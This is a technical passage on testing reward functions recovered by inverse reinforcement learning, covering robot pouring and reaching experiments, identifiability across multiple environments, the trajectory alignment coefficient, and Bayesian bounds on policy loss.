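For pouring, the policy worked far better than the cost it came from. Finn and colleagues explain that the cost was accurate only near the motions it had learned from. When the robot trained on a new cup position while the cost was still adapting, its attempts supplied information about that position. They note that one can keep the policy and discard the cost. The policy's 84.7% is therefore evidence that the method can train robots, and the 34% is the better measure of the recovered cost. The adversarial IRL rewards that Gleave and colleagues tested in simulation had the same problem.

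The plate cost may have transferred better because its inputs described the gripper's position and speed relative to the target slot, so a new slot produced familiar inputs. For pouring, the robot had to find the cup from camera images.

Even a cost function that works for new policies can differ from the person's true one. In the reaching example, A and B both bring the hand to the cup, so both count as successes whatever the weight on effort. We can use success counts to rule out a reward that leads the robot away from the goal, but not to distinguish between rewards that lead it there in different ways.

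The robot may even succeed because it doesn't imitate the person. Li and colleagues consider demonstrators who control an arm with a joystick that moves only some of its axes at a time, so the demonstrations are slow and jerky even though the people know what they are doing. On a pick-and-place task with a real WidowX arm, the researchers' method took 12 seconds, while a policy that copied the demonstrations took 100. A trajectory-match test would count the method's departure from the demonstrations as a large error.

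The researchers' reward for each step is the increase in estimated closeness to the goal, f(s_{t+1}) − f(s_t). Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel, as they do in shaping, so a slow route gets the same total reward as a fast one. The preference for speed has to come from elsewhere, such as the discount factor they choose.

That's fine if the joystick was the only reason for the slow demonstrations. But someone carrying a full cup might move slowly on purpose. A robot that learned only her goal could rush the cup to the right place, and a researcher who checked only where the cup ended up would count the run as a success.

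Training sometimes includes a separate bonus for finishing the task, which makes success even weaker evidence for the recovered part of the reward. In *GenFlowRL*'s simulated experiments, a robot receives 0.25 for reaching a subgoal, up to 0.75 more for matching the reference motion, and 1 for completing the task. A high success rate alone can't show that the matching reward helped, so Yu and colleagues compared their method with training without a reference motion. They found that the reference helped most on difficult tasks, such as fitting a part over a peg.

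Physical runs take time, so the counts are often small. Shahryari and Doshi's patrol experiment had 7 successes out of 10 in one case and 4 out of 10 in the other. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives p = 0.37, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### What only hardware can test

A physical robot tests whether a planned motion works outside the computer. The simplest requirement is that the joints reach the planned angles at the planned times without hitting a limit or overloading the motors. Hoogerwerf checked this by recording YuMi's joint angles, which were similar to the computed ones. However, the robot's controller supplies whatever torque it needs to follow the commands, within its limits. The robot can therefore follow the path closely even if the model's torques, and therefore the effort term in the cost function, are wrong. Researchers who want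 to test that term should also record the motor torques.

Contact is harder to simulate than free movement. When Finn and colleagues designed a cost for the plate task by hand, the robot moved too fast and cracked a plate. A cost recovered from reaches through empty air has the same weakness, because those reaches contain no information about how hard to press. Running the robot with this cost on a task that involves contact can reveal the problem. Fixing it requires demonstrations with contact, because reweighting the old features would not supply the missing information.

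Delay can make a good cost look bad. Suppose a robot runs the distance-halving controller from the scalar example (b = 1), but its sensor lags by one step, so each command depends on the previous position. If the robot starts at rest at 8, it moves to 4, then 0, then −2, overshooting the target. With the same cost, a controller that accounted for the delay could work out the present position from the late reading and its last command, and halve the distance as before. The overshoot is therefore a reason to correct the model in the forward problem, not the cost weights.

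Unmodelled dynamics, such as friction or flexible gears, can have a similar effect. If friction reduces every step to 80% of what the controller intended, 60% of the distance remains after each step instead of half. Someone who inferred a cost function from this motion while still assuming b = 1 would get an effort weight of 3.75 instead of 2. The PR2 experiment reduced this problem by fitting its model of the dynamics to the robot's own attempts, whereas Hoogerwerf computed YuMi's motions in advance from a model.

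The friction example also suggests a use for robots that doesn't require them to imitate people. A researcher can program a robot with a known cost function, record it with the same cameras she uses for people, and check how far the recovered weights are from the programmed ones. This test includes real physical errors, but the robot still plans the way she programmed it to.

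## Which other tests work without the true reward?

Two rewards that fit the same recordings may lead to different predictions about how a person would move with a weight on her arm, or which of two movements she would prefer. Researchers can test these predictions without knowing the true reward. They can also calculate how much worse the results might be if they act on the wrong reward.

### A prediction for changed conditions

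For the frictionless joint in a horizontal plane, adding a load can show whether a person minimises squared torque or squared acceleration. Suppose she also dislikes spending time, so that turning the joint through an angle d in D seconds costs

D + 12·w·d²/D³.

Here 12·d²/D³ is the smallest total squared acceleration the movement can have, and w is its weight. The best duration is the fourth root of 36·w·d². If she minimises squared torque, w includes the square of the joint's moment of inertia. If she then straps on a mass that doubles the moment of inertia, w becomes four times as large and the movement √2 times as long, so 0.7 seconds becomes about 1 second. If she minimises squared acceleration instead, the movement still takes 0.7 seconds with the mass on.

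If she never came near an obstacle in the original recordings, putting one in her path can also show how much distance she likes to keep.

### When do two environments identify a reward?

An environment here means a set of states and actions, with the probability of each next state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume a demonstrator who makes mistakes in the way that maximum causal entropy IRL expects. They prove that the rewards that fit her policy in one environment are exactly those of the form

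r(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)].

π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, λ is her noise level, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over next states. The function v can assign any number to each state, so an environment with 100 states leaves 100 numbers undetermined.

If she has the same reward in two environments, the two expressions for it must be equal:

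λ·log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁·E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ·log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂·E₂[v₂(s′)].

There is one such equation for each combination of a state and an action. With N states, the unknowns are the N values of v₁ and the N values of v₂. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour in these tasks, so one degree of freedom always remains. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the data determine everything else if and only if

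rank [ I − γ₁T₁(a), I − γ₂T₂(a) ] = 2N − 1, with the rows for all actions a stacked on top of each other.

T(a) is the table of probabilities of moving between states under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The rank is the number of independent equations.

The earlier result that shaping is harmless in every environment still holds, because it applies to a bonus that depends on the next state. These rewards depend only on the current state and action, so they can include the bonus only as an average over next states, and that average changes with the environment.

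Rolland and colleagues checked the condition on 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions. The rank was 35 every time, as required. They also recovered a reward, up to a constant, on a grid of 100 squares by changing how often the demonstrator slipped.

The condition always fails if part of the state changes by itself, as the weather does. A person may enjoy sunshine, but she can't affect it, so her actions don't reveal how much she enjoys it. It may still be possible to predict the best policy in a new environment. On a grid with wind, Rolland and colleagues never identified the reward, but demonstrations under four wind patterns were enough to work out the best policy under others. In general, a reward that fits the observed environments is guaranteed to give the right policy in a new one if and only if watching the demonstrator there would reveal nothing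 more about her reward.

All of this assumes that the researcher knows the demonstrator's policies perfectly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how the rank condition can mislead when the number of demonstrations is limited. In its example, only one of two states gives a reward. Actions have no effect on the next state in one environment, and a single action has a tiny effect in another. The rank condition holds, but the demonstrator acts almost at random in both environments, so the true reward with its sign reversed explains the demonstrator's behaviour nearly as well. In a third environment, where actions have a larger effect, the policy for the reversed reward loses about 4.8, roughly the reward for five steps in the rewarding state.

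Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore use principal angles to measure how much two environments differ. Each environment has a set of reward changes that can't be detected from demonstrations in it, and the angles measure how closely the two sets line up. If the angles are large enough, a reward that fits the demonstrations from both environments well will also work in others. The loads on the joint must also differ enough, because raising its moment of inertia by 1% would lengthen the movement by less than four milliseconds, which ordinary variation would hide.

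### Choosing the next environment

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes a learner that picks environments one after another and sees the optimal policy in each. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing environments when each choice yields only a few demonstrations. The method first goes through the available environments in turn, then selects the one that would add the most information relative to what it already has.

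Information about a weight here means how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour would respond to a small change in that weight. Suppose the demonstrations so far provide 100 units of information about the weight on effort and 4 about the weight on smoothness. One environment would add 10 units about effort, a gain of 10%. Another would add 2 units about smoothness, a gain of 50%. The method selects the second environment because its percentage gain is larger.

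The researchers tested the method on simulated demonstrators in environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method collected 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, and the researchers then measured the worst loss of true reward across 1,000 new ones:

| How the method chose environments | Ten evenly different environments | Ten unevenly different environments |
|---|---|---|
| By information, from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
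| By information, after a warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| An earlier selection method | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Each in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| One environment throughout | 0.182 | 0.244 |

In the set where environments were about equally different from one another, most of the benefit came from using more than one, and choosing carefully added little. Selection mattered more when some environments were nearly redundant. With a set of 100 random mazes, choosing mazes by information, from the start, did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking each maze in turn did with 100.

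The method often chose mazes in which the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal. The simulated demonstrator then wandered at random, which showed that it valued all reachable squares equally. A person might stop trying instead, and a method that assumes random wandering would wrongly infer a preference for standing still. The method also requires the features and the noise level in advance.

### Transferring a reward is not the same as testing it

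*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to use a reward recovered in one environment to plan in another. If a researcher estimates the reward first and then plans with it, any fitting error in the estimate carries directly into the plan. The paper's minimax method instead solves the equations for both environments together. It chooses the solution with the smallest error in those equations, as measured by the test functions that best expose such errors. Near the correct solution, small fitting errors in the original environment then have almost no direct effect on the values in the new one.

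They tried this in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight treatment combinations. They had 2,500 episodes from a simulated expert and 25,000 episodes, without rewards, from an environment in which patients responded differently. At the lowest of three noise levels, the results were:

| Method | Loss of the new policy | Squared error in predicted values | Squared error in the reward |
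|---|---|---|---|
| Reward first, then plan | 0.171 | 83.4 | 5.6 |
| Both together | 0.168 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| Reward first, then a joint correction | 0.168 | 6.4 | 18.6 |

Solving the equations together gave far better predictions of each patient state's value, but only a slightly better policy. In the last two rows, one reward has nearly four times the squared error of the other, yet the policies are equally good, so a validation test that only compared policy quality would miss the difference.

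The method also doesn't determine which of the rewards that fit the demonstrations is the true one. It selects one by convention, fixing in advance the reward for giving no treatment. If that convention is wrong, the method can accurately transfer the wrong reward to a new environment. Checking for this error would still require observing the expert there.

### Why changed conditions are harder to use with people

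The theorems require the demonstrator to have the same reward in both environments and to know how each one works. A simulated demonstrator meets both requirements immediately. A person who has just had a weight strapped to her arm still plans partly for the unweighted arm, so her first movements reflect a wrong belief about her arm's inertia. Learning the new dynamics can take a long time. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) cites a report that people and exoskeletons, which are wearable robots that assist movement, took about 330 minutes to adapt to each other.

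Her goals may also change. Suppose she minimises squared acceleration but worries that the weight will slip, so she cares four times as much about moving gently. Her movement then takes √2 times as long, just as it would if she had been minimising squared torque.

Using several loads makes such a coincidence less likely. If she minimises squared torque, the duration of her movements should grow with the square root of the moment of inertia, to 1.41 times the original when the inertia doubles and 1.73 times when it triples. A change in her goal could explain the results only if it produced the same curve. The researcher can also let her practise with each load until her movements stop changing, then remove the load to see whether the original duration returns.

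Other assumptions of the theorems are harder to control. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that the earlier results, including the one for several environments, assume exponential discounting, in which each extra step of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people don't follow their idealised model of noise. They extend their results to a wider family of models but leave open whether any of these describes people better.

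A failed prediction therefore doesn't show which assumption was wrong. A successful one is more informative if the rival rewards predicted something clearly different. Mainprice and colleagues applied weights learned from pairs of people to people working beside a robot. Their test is a modest example because the two simpler costs could have performed better.

### Comparing a reward with people's rankings

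Another option is to show people several movements and ask which they prefer. Muslimani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how well a person's preferences agree with those that a reward implies. It is based on Kendall's tau-b, a standard rank correlation that allows for ties. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula as

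σ = (P − Q) / √( (P + Q + X₀)·(P + Q + Y₀) ).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Suppose a person watches four reaches. She likes A best, then B, and finds C and D equally bad. The recovered reward is 9 for A, 6 for B, 7 for C and 2 for D.

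| Pair | Person prefers | Reward prefers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | agree |
| A and C | A | A | agree |
| A and D | A | A | agree |
| B and C | B | C | disagree |
| B and D | B | B | agree |
| C and D | neither | C | only the person ties |

This gives P = 4, Q = 1, X₀ = 0 and Y₀ = 1, so σ = 3/√(5 × 6), or about 0.55. Four movements are too few for a serious test, because a random ranking without ties would match a person's strict ranking perfectly one time in 24.

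Unlike the EPIC distance, the coefficient can compare a reward directly with a person's judgements. But it uses only the order of the totals, so giving A 20 points instead of 9 would leave it unchanged. Muslimani and colleagues also define it for probability distributions over trajectories, which can help reveal such differences. With A at 9 points, getting B for certain (6 points) scores higher than a coin toss between A and D (5.5 on average). With A at 20, the coin toss scores higher (11 on average).

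Asking people to rank trajectories quickly becomes impractical as the number grows. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) calculate the coefficient from 500 trajectories, which form 124,750 pairs. They rank the trajectories with a known reward instead of asking people, so their scores show how well the method recovers that reward, not how well it matches human judgement. With human participants, a researcher should choose pairs on which the candidate rewards disagree, and repeat some of them to see how often people contradict themselves.

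The same paper suggests a way to separate features that always rise and fall together. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learn a reward from preferences between made-up trajectories, whose feature totals they choose at random, even if no real movement could produce them. In the scalar example with b = 1, a person could in principle compare a high-effort movement with small steps to a low-effort movement with large steps, but she would have to judge effort from a description, without feeling it.

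### Learning what one person values

Park and Collins want to learn a person's reward from her preferences over outcomes, such as how much energy she uses while walking with an assistive device. She tries a new setting of the device, the researcher measures the outcomes, and she says whether she prefers the new setting to the previous one. One model learns how settings affect her outcomes, and another learns how she values those outcomes. The method uses both models to look for the next setting that would resolve the most uncertainty about close choices.

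So far Park and Collins have tested it only on simulated users. With 30 of them and eight outcomes, the method needed 413 comparisons to reduce the error on new pairs to 10%. Choosing settings at random needed 958. At two minutes per comparison, that is about 14 hours instead of 32. For pairs that weren't close, about 50 comparisons were enough.

Leaving out a relevant outcome did much more damage than adding an irrelevant one. A reward modeled as a weighted sum of the outcomes never reached 10%, because the simulated users' rewards weren't weighted sums. Movement researchers who assume a weighted sum could run into the same limit.

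A study with real people could measure the error on new preferences in the same way, since the measurement requires only their answers. But it would test only whether the reward predicts people's choices, which may not reflect what drives their movements.

### Do stated preferences match the objective behind a movement?

A person may admire a slow, graceful reach and still grab her own coffee quickly. Watching a video, she can't feel how tiring a movement was. Having her perform both movements before comparing them would help with that, but her answer would still be a judgement after the fact.

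Some evidence shows how closely people follow a stated objective. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave 11 people a reward function or asked them to design one, then had them demonstrate the task. On average, 14% of their demonstrations were suboptimal for that reward in a grid world and 8% in a driving task. These were simple tasks on a screen, and the errors could be slips rather than signs of a different objective. The gap between stated objective and behaviour could be larger for practised arm movements, which people control with little conscious thought.

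People can also fail to act on what they value because their attention is elsewhere. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee past a laptop. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so her distance from the laptop varies a lot. In the paper's model, the probability of a demonstration depends on each feature's weight multiplied by the attention she pays to it. Zero weight and zero attention therefore produce the same behaviour, and more demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish them.

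Merker and colleagues look for features that vary more than they would if the person were controlling them. The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations. They report that this recovered rewards significantly better than asking random questions. But the question changes the behaviour. If a person who had ignored a laptop now keeps well away from it, her new demonstrations show what she wants the robot to do. An assistant should learn that, but a scientist who wants to explain her original movement needs the reward that ignores the laptop.

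### How much could the wrong reward cost?

Instead of choosing a single reward, Bayesian IRL gives each candidate a probability:

P(R | D) is proportional to P(D | R)·P(R).

P(R) is the probability of reward R before seeing the demonstrations D, and P(D | R) is the probability that a person with reward R would produce them. Combining these gives the posterior, P(R | D). Trinh and colleagues calculate P(D | R) with the same kind of exponential choice model as maximum-entropy IRL.

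They then ask how badly the robot's policy would do under each reward that remains plausible:

loss = (V_best − V_robot) / (V_best − V_random).

Each V is the total reward that a policy would collect. A loss of 0 is perfect, and a loss of 1 is as bad as acting at random. For the coffee example, the posterior might look like this:

| Candidate reward | Posterior probability | Loss of the robot's policy |
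|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup upright and ignore the laptop | 90% | 0.02 |
| Keep the cup upright and avoid the laptop a little | 7% | 0.25 |
| Mainly avoid the laptop | 3% | 0.90 |

There is a 97% probability that the loss is at most 0.25, so 0.25 is the bound at the 95% level. If the user accepts a loss of 0.3, the robot can stop asking for demonstrations. At the 99% level the bound is 0.90, so the robot would need more. In practice there are too many candidates to list, so a computer draws a sample from the posterior. To allow for sampling error, Trinh and colleagues use a slightly worse value from the sorted losses. With 100 samples, they use the 99th smallest loss instead of the 95th.

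The bound can be low even if the weights remain unknown. In the scalar example with b = 1, all the costs that fit the demonstrations lead to the same policy, so the loss is zero. The same posterior gives a higher bound for b = 2, where the costs lead to different policies. A researcher can therefore use the bound to check whether the demonstrations suffice for one purpose but not another.

In simulated grid worlds, the bound came close to zero after five or six demonstrations and was almost always at least as high as the true loss. Older bounds, which don't use a posterior, required more than 1.6 million demonstrations for a loss of 0.1. In the study with 11 people, the robot stopped after seeing demonstrations in 22% of the states in the grid world and 25% in the driving task. Two simpler stopping rules required demonstrations in 45% to 69% of the states. One of them stopped the robot when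 its policy no longer changed, which can happen just because the last few demonstrations repeated the same information. People rated the policies from the Bayesian method higher on average, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The bound holds only if the assumed model of the person is correct. Trinh and colleagues replaced some simulated demonstrations with suboptimal ones. The rate at which the robot wrongly declared that it had seen enough demonstrations stayed below 5% until about 20% of them were suboptimal. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, because extra data can concentrate the posterior further on the wrong reward.

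Suppose the person in the scalar example plans only one step ahead, with an effort weight of 1 and no penalty on step size. With b = 1, a method that assumes far-sighted planning concludes that halving the distance at each step is optimal for her, so its bound on the loss approaches zero. But under her true cost, a far-sighted controller would leave only 38% of the distance after each step, and halving it instead raises that cost by about 3%. Held-out recordings wouldn't reveal the error, because the method would predict them perfectly. Recording her with b = 2 would reveal it, because she would leave 20% of the distance after each step, while every far-sighted cost that fitted the original recordings predicts at least 27%.
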